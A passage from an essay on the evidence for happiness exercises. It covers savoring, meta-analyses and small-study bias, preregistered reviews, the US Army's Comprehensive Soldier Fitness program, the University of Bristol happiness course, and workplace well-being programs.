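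Using the slider lowered people's happiness on both the number scale and the face. Trying to be happy mainly lowered their reported mood. Schooler and colleagues suggest that monitoring distracts people from the music and leads them to compare how happy they are with how happy they hoped to be. They also acknowledge that monitoring may only have made people more accurate, while those who just listened assumed afterwards that the music must have cheered them up. Both effects might also be weaker with a favorite song than with Stravinsky.

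They also surveyed 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999 and later asked how the night had gone. About 83% had enjoyed it less than they expected. On a ten-point scale, enjoyment fell short of expectations by an average of 2.43 points among people who had planned a big party, 1.57 among those who had planned a small celebration, and 0.9 among those with no plans to celebrate.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because disappointment here is expected enjoyment minus actual enjoyment, so people who expected more would be more disappointed by an equally enjoyable night. Each extra point of expected enjoyment went with 0.82 points more disappointment. The figure would have been a full point if expectations had made no difference to how much people enjoyed the night. So people who expected more seem to have enjoyed themselves slightly more, by about 0.18 points for each extra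 point they expected. The result for preparation is more troubling, because among people with similar expectations, those who planned to spend more time preparing were more disappointed.

*Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness* (Hansenne, 2021) describes a 2011 experiment in which Iris Mauss and colleagues led some people to value happiness more just before watching a cheerful film clip. Those people then felt less happy than the others. Mauss's group also wrote a questionnaire with items such as "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me". People who agreed more strongly with the items were less satisfied with life and had more symptoms of depression.

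Hansenne found the same pattern among 683 Belgians, but the correlations were modest (−.15 with life satisfaction and .27 with symptoms of depression) and don't show what causes what. Someone who is depressed has good reason to worry about her happiness, and several of the items seem to measure worry as much as desire. In *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of Spanish women, valuing happiness was linked to more negative affect but not significantly to the other two measures of well-being.

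Culture may also matter. In a comparison that Hansenne describes, valuing happiness was associated with lower well-being in the United States (r = −.26), had no clear relationship with it in Germany, and was associated with higher well-being in Russia (r = .31) and East Asia (r = .25). One explanation is that Russians and East Asians think of pursuing happiness as something people do by spending time with others, while Americans who want to be happy may be more likely to wonder whether they are.

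Planning for enjoyment seems to differ from worrying about it. Hansenne also measured "prioritizing positivity", which means choosing activities one expects to enjoy, like arranging lunch with a friend. Belgians who did this more were more satisfied with life (.27) and had fewer symptoms of depression (−.17). Again the causation could run either way, and Hansenne points out that not everyone is free to plan their day around what they enjoy.

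### Looking at the rose

Savoring exercises avoid some of this trouble by giving people something to focus on besides their own happiness. The walker looks for dogs and flowers, and the photographer tries to get the light right. Neither has to rate her happiness on a scale of one to nine, and any good feeling comes while she is busy with something else.

But Bryant holds that people must be aware of their enjoyment to savor it, or else they are merely having a pleasant time. He describes an exercise for chronic drug users in which patients attend to a rose's color, texture and scent. When they notice a good feeling, they turn to it until it fades, and then they go back to the rose. The switching is meant to slow the fading. Bryant thinks the trouble starts when people keep evaluating their feelings, because that leaves too little attention for the experience.

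This distinction would explain why the Taiwanese students still gained while attending to their good feelings, but the people with the slider did worse. The students noticed their feelings during something they had chosen, and didn't have to score them from moment to moment. If Bryant is right, an app that kept prompting users for a happiness rating during a savoring walk would make the walk less beneficial.

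Analyzing a pleasure may also spoil it, which is a problem for the instruction to identify what makes each thing pleasant. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who scrutinized their own amusement found cartoons less funny. In another, people who analyzed why they liked different posters were less satisfied two weeks later with the one they had taken home. Yu and colleagues cite research by Lyubomirsky in which thinking about a happy experience improved well-being but writing or talking about it did not, perhaps because organizing the experience interfered with the feeling. But people do benefit from writing down three good things, which suggests that examining a pleasure doesn't always spoil it.

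Some critics think people should aim at feelings even less. *Contextual Positive Psychology*, a critique of how schools use these exercises, argues for encouraging people to do things they value, even when those things aren't always pleasant, and for treating good feelings as a frequent result. A savoring walk only partly fits this advice because its purpose is enjoyment.

Bryant has proposed an experiment to help settle where people should direct their attention. Researchers would randomly vary how long people attend to something pleasant before turning to their feelings, and how long they stay with those feelings before turning back. Another group would get no instructions.

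## The reviews that shrank the average effect

In trials, savoring exercises raised well-being by an average of 0.51 standard deviations and gratitude exercises by 0.19. Estimates from reviews that pool all kinds of happiness exercises differ even more. In 2009 two psychologists averaged 49 studies and got an effect of 0.61. Ten years later another team got 0.16 from the same 49 results, mainly because they treated small trials differently.

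### Two averages

Sin and Lyubomirsky published the first meta-analysis of happiness exercises in 2009, and researchers cited it nearly 2,000 times over the next ten years. They reported results as r, the correlation between being in the exercise group and scoring well afterwards. With groups of equal size, r converts to the more familiar d by d = 2r/√(1 − r²). They found r = .29 (d = 0.61) for well-being and, from 25 studies, r = .31 (d = 0.65) for depression. If d = 0.61 were right, about 73% of people who did an exercise would be happier afterwards than the average person who didn't.

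Sin and Lyubomirsky defined happiness exercises broadly enough to include mindfulness training for people with brain injuries and forgiveness therapy for incest survivors. They also included some studies that did not assign people at random. Some of the studies came from their own libraries or from colleagues, so nobody can repeat their search.

Bolier and colleagues were stricter, accepting only randomized trials of exercises from the positive psychology tradition, published from 1998 onward. In these 39 studies, with 6,139 participants, the effect was 0.34 for subjective well-being (r = .17), 0.20 for psychological well-being and 0.23 for depression. Without a few extreme results, the figures fell to 0.26, 0.17 and 0.18. Bolier and colleagues thought their effects were smaller than those in the 2009 review because their studies were better. In their data, studies with weaker designs did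 show larger effects on depression.

White and colleagues suspected another reason: Sin and Lyubomirsky had given every study the same weight regardless of size, and neither team had adequately corrected for small-study bias.

### Why small trials mislead

Suppose three trials test the same exercise. The trial with 20 people finds an effect of 0.8, the one with 50 finds 0.5, and the one with 500 finds 0.1. If each trial counts equally, the average is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.47. If each person counts equally, it is (20 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.1)/570 = 0.16. The first average makes the exercise look about three times as effective, although 500 of the 570 people were in the trial that found almost no effect.

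The 2009 review's average gave equal weight to two studies of very different sizes. One, of people with brain injuries, compared ten who had mindfulness training with three who did not. White and colleagues calculate its effect on well-being as r = .69, or a d of about 1.9. The other was the eight-month study in which students wrote gratitude letters or imagined a bright future. It had 319 participants, and its effects were r = .08 and .03.

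Weighting trials by size does not fully correct the average if the small trials that get published are the ones that overestimated the effect by chance. In a small trial, a few unusually cheerful people in one group can change the result a lot, so the estimate may be far too high or far too low. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and an effect must be very large to be significant in a small trial. With two equal groups, it has to be about 0.94 in a trial of 20 people, about 0.57 in a trial of 50, and about 0.18 in a trial of 500.

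If the true effect is 0.1, roughly 3% of 20-person trials will show a significant benefit, and their average effect will be about 1.1. In 500-person trials, the significant results will average about 0.23. A reviewer who can find only the significant trials will therefore overestimate the effect in both cases, but by far more when the trials are small.

(The two smaller trials in the first example fall just short of significance. A researcher with several questionnaires could probably find one on which the difference was big enough. Large trials cost so much that researchers are likelier to publish them whatever they find.)

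Small trials can also show larger effects legitimately, because researchers can give more help to fewer people. White and colleagues calculate that in a trial of "well-being therapy" for 16 people with an anxiety disorder, the effects on six scales of psychological well-being were r = .40 to .63. In a non-randomized study of a version of the therapy for 111 school pupils, the effects on the same scales ranged from −.21 to .04. The first result may be a fluke, or the therapy may work for anxious adults but not for pupils who are mostly fine. We can't distinguish between these explanations with a statistical correction for small-study bias, so the correction may remove some real benefit along with the bias.

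### What the reanalysis left

White and colleagues first re-averaged the effect sizes reported in each earlier review, giving more weight to larger studies. Then they recalculated the effects from the original papers. When a study had several comparison groups, they chose the most neutral one, so for the 2003 gratitude study they compared listing blessings with listing ordinary events rather than hassles.

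At both stages, White's team checked for small-study bias with a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, the imprecise studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If those with weak or negative results are missing, the plot is lopsided. Sin and Lyubomirsky had noticed that their plot was lopsided, but calculated that it would take a great many unpublished studies with null results to make the average effect non-significant. White's team object that this calculation concerns whether the effect is above zero, not how big it is, and that it assumes the unpublished studies found no effect, when some may have found harm.

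They corrected for the bias with limit meta-analysis, which extrapolates to a trial with no sampling error.

| Outcome | r as first reported | Weighted by precision | Also corrected for small-study bias | Corrected, from the original papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being (2009 review) | .29 | .24 | .08 | .10 |
| Depression (2009 review) | .31 | .25 | .04 | −.03 |
| Subjective well-being (2013 review) | .17 | .17 | .13 | .13 |
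| Psychological well-being (2013 review) | .10 | .09 | .02 | .02 |
| Depression (2013 review) | .11 | .10 | .02 | .10 |

Weighting alone lowered the 2009 figure for well-being only from .29 to .24. White and colleagues used a random-effects average, which allows for real differences in how well the exercises work and so gives small trials more weight than they would get if trials were weighted only by number of participants. In the three-trial example, if true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, this method gives about 0.34, between the 0.47 and the 0.16. Correcting for small-study bias lowered the well-being figure much further, from .24 to .08.

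White and colleagues conclude that happiness exercises raise well-being, with an effect of about r = .10 (d = 0.2). The effect on depression nearly disappeared in the studies from the 2009 review. In those from the 2013 review, it ranged from .02 to .15, depending on the method and whether one extreme study was included. The depression results matter less for people who are not ill, since they have few symptoms to reduce.

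Their title, which calls the effects "much smaller than previously reported", fits the 2009 review better than the 2013 one. For subjective well-being, the outcome closest to what most people mean by happiness, Bolier's studies showed no clear sign of small-study bias, and the correction only reduced d from 0.34 to 0.26. But the confidence interval for the corrected estimate runs from about zero to about 0.5, so the effect could be anything from trivial to fairly large.

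The reanalysis also relied on the earlier reviewers' choice of studies. Other psychologists had criticized Bolier's team for leaving out everything before 1998 and any trial that didn't mention "positive psychology", and White and colleagues agree. Their own quick search found more than 200 relevant studies, over three times as many as the earlier reviews had used. They also had to drop studies that reported too little data, and they list no effect size for happiness from the field's best-known trial, the 2005 internet trial. They therefore treat r = .10 as provisional.

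### Folk and Dunn's stricter tests

Correcting a biased set of trials is difficult because nobody knows the results of the missing ones. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, psychologists at the University of British Columbia, instead set aside most of the old trials and examined only the best.

Folk and Dunn's first review, from 2023, began when a journalist asked how good the evidence was for popular advice on happiness. They searched the web for phrases such as "how to be happy" and noted what the articles recommended. The five most common suggestions were expressing gratitude, being sociable, exercising, practising meditation or mindfulness, and spending time in nature (What Works Centre for Wellbeing, *Growing a stronger evidence base for happiness*, 2023). They found over 500 studies of these five, but only 57 met their standards.

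Dunn says in Science News' *Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness* that 95% of the experiments on meditation, physical exercise and nature had too few people to be trustworthy by current standards. Those standards require large trials because small effects are hard to detect. A trial needs almost 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

Folk and Dunn found a dozen experiments on physical exercise that were large enough, but none was preregistered. In five, people felt happier after a single workout, but only compared with people who had done something dull, such as sitting in silence or watching a documentary about bookbinding. Four large experiments, also not preregistered, supported spending time in nature. The evidence was better for gratitude lists, which had consistent benefits in several cultures, and for talking to strangers, which improved people's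 mood in two large preregistered experiments.

Folk and Dunn's second review covered any strategy for becoming happier but included only preregistered experiments, which left 48 papers. Scientific American's *Here's the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny* describes some of them. In one, more than 900 undergraduates either expressed gratitude in letters, texts or social media posts or listed what they had done that day. The next day, those who had expressed gratitude were happier and more satisfied with their lives than the others. Other experiments found that people also became happier when they spent money on others or received cash, and that workers did when they were allowed to nap.

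Random acts of kindness, which positive psychologists have recommended for twenty years, made no difference to well-being in a preregistered four-week trial. The trial compared people who did kind things for others with people who did kind things for themselves or listed their daily activities. However, *A narrative review of the consistency, rigor and generalizability of experiments* on prosocial behavior and happiness cites two meta-analyses in which helping others made people slightly but consistently happier. Those averages may include small trials that found an effect by chance, which preregistration is meant to exclude, but one four-week trial can't show that kindness never works.

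Folk and Dunn found three preregistered experiments on sociability. In one, 71 adults spent a week trying to be bold, talkative and outgoing, while 76 others tried to be modest, calm and quiet. The outgoing group reported better moods, though natural introverts gained less. Some of the difference may come from the comparison group, because deliberately keeping quiet for a week could lower a person's mood, much as listing hassles does.

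Experiments on smiling show how preregistration can change a result. In 1988, 92 students looked at cartoons while holding a pen either in their teeth, which forces a sort of grin, or in their lips. Those with the grin found the cartoons slightly funnier. When 17 laboratories repeated this with 1,894 people, the effect disappeared. Later, about two dozen laboratories in 19 countries tested nearly 4,000 people. Holding the pen again had no clear effect, but people who copied a photograph of a smiling person did report better moods. The idea that smiling can improve mood was therefore partly right, but the 1988 experiment was poor evidence for it.

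Even the strategies that passed had small effects. Dunn compares them to a diet on which people lose about four pounds, and thinks the effects are small partly because preregistration stops researchers from adjusting their analysis until they get a larger effect.

### Too strict?

Simon Goldberg, who studies meditation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objects in the Scientific American article (first published in *Knowable Magazine*) that Folk and Dunn were "throwing lots of babies out with the bathwater". They had considered only two preregistered studies of meditation and left out hundreds of others. Goldberg thinks meditation obviously reduces anxiety and depression. That could be true and still be weak evidence about healthy people, the group Folk and Dunn were interested in, but he is right that a lack of preregistered trials is not evidence that something fails. Dunn agrees,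 and says she isn't calling these strategies snake oil.

Geoffrey Bird, a neuroscientist at Oxford, made a more general objection to the first review in comments for the Science Media Centre. He said that preregistration "doesn't magically make a bad study good" and that researchers have ways of combining small studies. Combining them reduces the effect of chance because lucky and unlucky results cancel out, but only if the unlucky results are available. If those results are not published, adding more published trials makes the average more precise without making it more accurate, as the 2009 review illustrates.

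Dunn is strict because people have little time. Someone with two jobs and children may have twenty minutes to herself in a day, and bad advice wastes them. When the advice fails, she may also conclude that nothing will make her happier.

Folk and Dunn have since organized a trial big enough to avoid these arguments. Their Global Happiness Megastudy aims to recruit at least 30,000 volunteers around the world to do short exercises, according to The Jerusalem Post's *What makes us happy*. Even with the volunteers divided into 20 groups, it would have a good chance of detecting differences of 0.1. The organizers also say in Positive News' *What’s the true secret to happiness* that they want volunteers from outside the rich Western countries that supplied most of the earlier volunteers.

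### The favorable reviews

Most large reviews are more encouraging. In the biggest, which combines 198 meta-analyses covering about half a million people, the psychologist Alan Carr and his colleagues found that the exercises have a small to medium effect on well-being. They counted mindfulness, yoga-like practices and physical exercise as positive psychology, so their average is weak evidence about the effect of a gratitude list. Lucciarini, Carr and colleagues (2025) later had to search the same 198 meta-analyses for brief, stand-alone exercises that teachers could fit into a school day.

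An earlier review by Carr's group, *Effectiveness of positive psychology interventions* (Carr, 2021), pooled 347 studies with over 72,000 participants and found an effect on well-being of 0.39. But the programs averaged ten sessions over six weeks, and the participants included children and patients. Agteren (2021) also combined people with and without illnesses in a review of 419 trials, and described the effects as "moderate at best" and the quality of the evidence as generally low to moderate.

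Wilkie, Fisher and colleagues published the review that best fits people who are well, *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Their preregistered review included 183 trials with 22,811 adults and excluded anyone whom researchers described as having a particular illness or disorder. Some participants were probably still low or stressed, as in most such trials.

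A network meta-analysis can compare two activities that nobody has tested against each other. No trial in this one compared yoga with single happiness exercises, but yoga beat no treatment by 0.49 and the exercises beat no treatment by 0.41, which suggests that yoga is better by about 0.08. The full calculation, which uses every path through the network, gives 0.09 with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.38, so we can't tell which is better. The method works only if the yoga trials and the happiness exercise trials had similar participants and comparison groups.

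| Activity | Effect on well-being compared with no treatment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Physical exercise combined with a psychological exercise | 0.73 | 0.27 to 1.20 |
| Yoga | 0.49 | 0.26 to 0.73 |
| Compassion training | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.63 |
| Mindfulness | 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.54 |
| Physical exercise | 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.57 |
| A single happiness exercise, such as three good things | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
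| A mix of psychological methods | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.56 |
| Acceptance and commitment therapy | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.75 |
| A program of several happiness exercises | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.58 |
| Educational material | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Time in nature | 0.05 | −0.38 to 0.47 |

The order of the table means little. The evidence for the combination at the top comes from three studies, all involving walking, and two of them had a high risk of bias. Only one compared the combination directly with no treatment, and it lasted ten minutes. Wilkie and colleagues found only one significant difference between any of the activities, and it was between that combination and time in nature. Someone choosing between yoga, a run and a list of good things would be sensible to pick the one she likes.

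Programs of several exercises did slightly worse than single exercises, although they had done better in Agteren's review. The two results in the table overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Without the trials at high risk of bias, the programs no longer had a significant effect (0.26, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.63).

Wilkie and colleagues rated 110 of the 183 trials (60%) as having a high risk of bias and only 12 as having a low risk. Yet they rated the certainty of 71% of their comparisons between activities as moderate, 26% as low, 3% as very low and none as high. The two sets of ratings are compatible because certainty also depends on factors besides bias, such as how precise the estimates are and whether direct and indirect comparisons agree.

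The funnel plot was clearly lopsided here too. Wilkie and colleagues still think publication bias barely affected their conclusions, because the results hardly changed when they removed the trials with the highest risk of bias, removed the smallest trials, or added seven unpublished ones. These checks are partly reassuring, but the reviewers defined a small trial as one with fewer than 45 people. A trial of 45 still needs an effect of about 0.6 to be significant, so many of the remaining trials could have been published because they found a large effect by chance.

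### Which figure suits a healthy adult

These reviews disagree partly because they cover different interventions. Carr's 0.39 is for a six-week program that might involve a therapist, while a healthy adult who tries three good things does it alone. Guidance seems to help. *The effects of psychological interventions on well-being* pooled 46 trials that all used the same questionnaire and found larger effects when somebody guided the participants. Its overall effect was 0.25 compared with groups that did nothing. Its higher-quality trials also had larger effects, so stricter quality standards don't always shrink the result.

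The choice of comparison group probably matters more. In *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier*, a synthesis of findings from an online archive, people who imagined their best possible future gained 5.1 points in happiness, but only 0.5 points more than the controls. Wilkie and colleagues included trials in which the comparison group waited, sat still or carried on as usual, and excluded trials whose only comparison was a placebo task. Their 0.41 for a single exercise therefore includes whatever people gain from doing any pleasant assignment and expecting it to work. About half of Bolier's studies compared the exercise with a placebo or another activity, which may be one reason Bolier's figure is lower. The savoring trials also showed larger effects against passive groups than against active ones.

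Whether to subtract the placebo effect may depend on the question. A woman deciding whether to write down three good things tonight needs the comparison with doing nothing, because that is her alternative. If expecting to feel better makes her feel better, she has gained something. But the 0.41 is probably also inflated by things that won't benefit her, such as the disappointment of people on a waiting list, volunteers politely reporting what the researchers hope to hear, and the publication of small trials that found large effects by chance. A psychologist who wants to know whether looking for the causes of three good things does anything special needs the comparison with a placebo. The exercise's advantage disappeared in the replications where the comparison group recalled happy memories.

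For a healthy adult doing one exercise alone, an effect size of 0.2 is a reasonable estimate, and 0.4 is about the most she should expect. On a life satisfaction scale like Diener's, that is a gain of 1 to 2.5 points out of 35. Nearly all of the evidence comes from questionnaires completed soon after the exercises ended. Bolier and colleagues still found small benefits after three to six months, but Wilkie and colleagues had too few long-term results to analyze. Someone who does the exercise for a week and then stops shouldn't count on being any happier five months later.

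## Programmes for whole institutions: the US Army and a university happiness course

A gain of 0.2 standard deviations is small for one person, but an institution could offer the exercises to thousands of people at once for little money. In 2009, the US Army began requiring all its soldiers to train in psychological fitness. About a decade later, the University of Bristol started an optional happiness course for first-year students. Neither programme was for people who were ill, and both taught participants to look for good things.

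### From classrooms to brigades

The Army created its program, Comprehensive Soldier Fitness, in response to rising rates of suicide and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among soldiers who had fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Army Balances Physical, Mental Fitness Training* (Carden, 2009) reports that the program's director, Brigadier General Rhonda Cornum, wanted the Army to treat psychological health as it treats physical health, with regular tests and training. The aim was to make all soldiers a little stronger before anything bad happened to them.

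The Army based its program on the Penn Resiliency Program, which Seligman and his colleagues had developed mainly to prevent depression in schoolchildren and students. *The Dark Side of “Comprehensive Soldier Fitness”* (Eidelson, Pilisuk and Soldz, 2011) cites a 2009 meta-analysis of 17 controlled studies of the Penn program. The program slightly reduced mild symptoms of depression, but only in children already at high risk, and it did no better than other prevention programs. It also worked better when taught by trained research staff than by people from the community. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Steenkamp, Nash and Litz, 2013) adds that nobody had tested it on soldiers or against PTSD. The Army also did no pilot study, which supporters of the Army's program justified by the urgency of the problem.

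The Army trained mid-career sergeants to teach the course to their own units. *The Comprehensive Soldier Fitness Program Evaluation* (Lester, Harms and colleagues, 2011) describes their training, which took about 80 hours. One of the skills, "Hunt the Good Stuff", is close to the three good things exercise. Soldiers also learned to identify their character strengths, to breathe slowly under stress, to stop imagining the worst, and to respond warmly to other people's good news. Every year they had to fill in an online questionnaire about their emotional, social, family and spiritual fitness.

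By 2013 the program had reached more than a million soldiers. It cost $125 million, or very roughly $125 each. Seligman's center at the University of Pennsylvania received a $31 million contract without competitive bidding.

### What changed in eight brigades

In December 2011 the Army published an evaluation of the sergeants' training. About six months after the Army issued detailed teaching instructions, the researchers compared the scores of four brigades that had received trainers with those of four that had not. They adjusted for earlier differences and put every measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

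| Measure | Without trainers | With trainers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 77.7 | 79.7 | 2.0 |
| Character | 70.6 | 72.2 | 1.6 |
| Catastrophizing (expecting the worst) | 31.9 | 30.3 | −1.6 |
| Emotional fitness overall | 66.7 | 68.0 | 1.3 |
| Depression | 21.4 | 20.6 | −0.8 |
| Positive affect | 60.7 | 61.2 | 0.5 |

The brigades with trainers did significantly better on eight of 19 measures, including the first four in the table, but not on depression or positive affect, so soldiers who had learned to hunt for the good stuff did not clearly feel better. On overall emotional fitness, the advantage was 0.13 standard deviations for soldiers aged 18 to 24 and 0.05 for older ones. Lester and colleagues still announced "sound scientific evidence" that the program worked, and the Army's news service repeated the claim in Vergun (2012), *Study concludes Master Resilience Training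 effective*. The program's online lessons had had no impact, according to a footnote in the evaluation.

Lester and colleagues defended the small effects by comparing the program to public health campaigns, in which a small benefit to each person can add up. This argument is reasonable. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the lowest-scoring 10% of soldiers are in serious trouble. If training raised every score by 0.1 standard deviations, the share below that cutoff would fall to about 8.4%, or 16,000 fewer soldiers in a million. But this works only if training helps the most troubled soldiers as much as everyone else, and if higher scores mean less trouble. The questionnaire did not measure PTSD. The trained brigades gained about half a percentage point in emotional fitness over the six months, and Steenkamp and colleagues doubt that a gain of this size would prevent PTSD.

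It's also unclear whether the training caused the differences. Eidelson and Soldz (2012), in *Does Comprehensive Soldier Fitness Work?*, point out that the Army did not assign trainers to brigades at random. Half of the soldiers in the trained brigades deployed during the study, while most of those in the other brigades did not. Deployed soldiers live together around the clock, which might by itself explain why friendship showed the largest difference. About 65% of soldiers without trainers and 45% of those with them also left the study before the final questionnaire, though Lester and colleagues found no sign that this had distorted the scores.

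Eidelson and Soldz also object that the main analysis treated soldiers as independent of one another, although soldiers in a brigade share commanders and living conditions. If a soldier's brigade accounted for 1% of the variance in scores, the nearly 10,000 soldiers in the final comparison would provide only as much information as about 740 independent people. (The effective number is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of soldiers per brigade and ρ is the brigade's share of the variance. The divisor here is about 13.4.) Among 740 people, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations can easily arise by chance. Lester and colleagues checked how similar soldiers with the same trainer were and judged the similarity too small to matter, but they didn't report the same check for brigades.

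Of 66 trainers who answered a survey, 18 had not served as their company's trainer at any time during the study. Soldiers who actually received the training may therefore have gained more than the averages suggest.

The psychologist George Bonanno told PBS that the Army should have added an active control, a third group whose soldiers learned to relax or to lead better. Lester conceded that "the study isn't perfect" but pointed to the huge number of soldiers in it. A large sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't make the groups comparable.

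### Training or experiment?

Eidelson, Pilisuk and Soldz thought the Army was conducting research on a million people who had not consented. Seligman had called the program the largest study psychology had ever been involved in. When a radio interviewer asked Cornum whether it was the largest experiment ever, she replied, "We're describing it as training." If the program was training, the Army didn't need soldiers' consent, just as it doesn't need their consent to teach them to march. But armies have long experience of marching, while the idea that happiness exercises would protect soldiers in combat was still a hypothesis.

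The critics also worried that the training could do harm. A soldier who believes it has made her resilient might underestimate danger, or be ashamed to ask for help when she can't cope. A soldier who recovers quickly from one trauma might be sent back to face another. Eidelson and colleagues had no evidence that any of this had happened, but they argued that the Army should have looked for it in a pilot study, since other well-meant prevention programs have done harm. In *A Critical Examination of the U.S. Army's Comprehensive Soldier Fitness Program*, Nicholas Brown, one of the critics of the happiness pie chart, raises similar doubts about whether a program designed for schoolchildren can help with the trauma of war and whether the Army's questionnaires are reliable.

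Seligman replied to such objections before most of them appeared. The leading American psychology journal devoted its January 2011 issue, which he co-edited, to the program. According to Scientific American's *Beware the military-psychological complex*, none of the articles questioned the program's scientific or ethical soundness. In the last article, he and Raymond Fowler, a former head of the American Psychological Association, argued that elected governments decide on wars and soldiers carry them out, so withholding psychologists' help from soldiers would be "simply wrong". They also thought the good done by building soldiers' fitness "far outweighs any harm".

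Their first point seems right to me as far as it goes, because a soldier the Army will deploy anyway is better off if she can cope.

But it is a reason to give soldiers help that works, and nobody had yet shown that this program worked. The second point assumes the benefit that the critics were asking the Army to show.

Eidelson and Soldz asked the Army to consider retracting its evaluation. The program continued, and CNA's *Examining Army Prevention Programs of Record for allignment with the Army SEM* (2023) still lists it under a newer name, Comprehensive Soldier and Family Fitness.

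### A happiness course for credit

The Bristol course also began with worry about suicide. Spivack reports in *This free college course could make you resilient to stress* that eleven Bristol students killed themselves between October 2016 and April 2018. Bruce Hood, a psychology professor there, wanted to know whether well-being could be taught, and based his course on one his former doctoral student Laurie Santos had created at Yale.

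The Science of Happiness is an optional course with no exams, and students earn credit toward their degree by taking part. *Evaluation of a credit-bearing online administered happiness course on undergraduates’ mental well-being* (Hobbs, Jelbert and colleagues, 2022) describes the online version, which lasted 11 weeks. Each week students watched recorded lectures, joined a live session, and met for an hour in a "happiness hub" of up to eight people led by an older student. They also tried exercises in their own time and wrote about them in a journal. The exercises included three good things, a gratitude letter, acts of kindness and using signature strengths.

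Some students took the course in the autumn of 2020, while others who had signed up waited until the new year. On a well-being scale from 7 to 35, the average for the 166 students on the course stayed about the same, going from 21.3 to 21.6, while the average for the 198 who were waiting fell from 21.5 to 20.4. The difference between these changes is about 0.4 standard deviations, and it was about 0.3 six weeks after the course ended. On a four-question happiness scale, the groups barely differed.

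The year before, when the course was taught in person, students who took it improved by about 1.5 points while those waiting to take it stayed level, as Hood, Jelbert and Santos reported in *Benefits of a psychoeducational happiness course on university student mental well-being*. So the course seems to have raised well-being in an ordinary year and prevented a decline in a bad one.

Administrators assigned students to a term by timetable rather than at random. As a result, 69% of the students on the 2020 course were studying psychology, compared with 25% of those waiting, although adjusting for this did not change the results. A bigger problem is that the waiting students had no equivalent of the happiness hub, and during a lockdown an hour a week with seven other students might cheer people up whatever they talked about.

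In *Teaching well-being at scale*, people who took *The Science of Well-Being*, a free online course, gained more in well-being than people who took an online introduction to psychology. This makes it less likely that any interesting course would do as well, but people who enroll in a happiness course may be more ready to become happier than those who enroll in general psychology.

### Did practice keep students happier?

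*Long-term analysis of a psychoeducational course on university students' mental well-being* (Hobbs, Jelbert and colleagues, 2024) follows up the Bristol course. In May 2022 the team invited 905 former students to report on their well-being again, one to two years or more after the course, and 228 replied. The average well-being score was 20.9 before the course, 21.8 just after it and 21.3 at the follow-up. The remaining gain was too small to distinguish from no gain, and anxiety had returned to about its original level. Even so, 94% of the students would recommend the course.

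About half said they still used some of the techniques, most often gratitude exercises. These students were 1.16 points above their level before the course, while the others were 0.24 points below theirs. The university's summary, *Happiness can be learnt, but we have to work at it*, says that only students who kept applying what they had learned kept their improvement. That is true of these students, but it doesn't show that the continued practice was responsible.

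Suppose the exercises have no lasting effect. Half of the students have a good year and gain 2.2 points, and half have a bad year and lose 1.3. People who are doing well find it easier to keep a journal, so 70% of the first half continue the exercises, but only 30% of the second half do. Those who continue will be up by 1.15 points on average (0.7 × 2.2 − 0.3 × 1.3) and those who stop will be down by 0.25, which almost exactly matches the Bristol results.

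Hobbs and colleagues found that the students who continued had not been happier to begin with. But the course may still have suited those students better, or their lives may have gone better later. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they acknowledge that they don't know which way the causation runs. The students also reported their practice and their well-being in the same survey, so those in a good mood may have been more likely to remember practising.

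During the 2020 course, students who attended more sessions and completed more journal entries did not gain detectably more, which is a little evidence against a simple effect of practice. But nearly everyone attended and wrote a lot, so there was little variation to study. A better test would randomly assign half of the students who have just finished the course to continued help with practising, then compare the two groups a year later.

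### Well-being programs at work

Many employers offer programs that fall between these two, in that the employer chooses the program but workers can decline it. *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (Fleming, 2024) used a survey of 46,336 British workers in 233 organizations to compare participants in such programs with colleagues who had not taken part. Participants were no better off. Volunteering was the one exception and was associated with higher well-being, according to Inspiring Workplaces' *Workplace Health Benefits Fall Short in Enhancing Employee Happiness and Well-being* (2024).

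This comparison is cross-sectional, meaning it looks at everyone at a single time, so it could miss a real benefit. If workers who sign up for a stress class start 0.3 standard deviations below their colleagues, and the class raises them by 0.3, a survey taken afterward will find the two groups equal and the class will look useless. The comparison could also show a false benefit. Cheerful people may be more likely to volunteer, which would make volunteering look helpful even if it did nothing.

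Trials give more favorable results. Martínez-Martínez, Cruz-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Positive Psychology Interventions in Workplace Settings*, pooled 24 studies and found an effect of 0.50 on subjective well-being. But they rated only one study as good and 15 as poor, and only about half assigned people at random. The programs may work in trials, where researchers run them carefully, but not in ordinary offices. Or the 0.50 may be mostly bias, and Fleming's comparison may be closer to the truth. Neither the trials nor Fleming's comparison is good enough evidence to settle this.

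### Who chose the goal

Letting people refuse may make a program more effective as well as fairer. At Bristol, students who were less interested in raising their well-being benefited less, and Hobbs and colleagues cite a compulsory course at another university that had no effect on standard measures. The Army program's tiny effects fit this pattern, though soldiers and students differ in too many ways to blame compulsion alone. The Army also couldn't make soldiers think about a questionnaire just by requiring them to fill it in. Lester and colleagues had to discard data from 744 soldiers who, on both occasions, had given the same answer to a whole series of questions about their feelings.

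Choice also matters because institutions have their own reasons for wanting people to feel better. The Army needs soldiers who can keep fighting, and a soldier may want to keep fighting too, or may want to go home. Bristol would save money if fewer students needed counseling. A student's interests are closer to the university's than a soldier's are to the Army's, and a student who finds the exercises silly can take another course.

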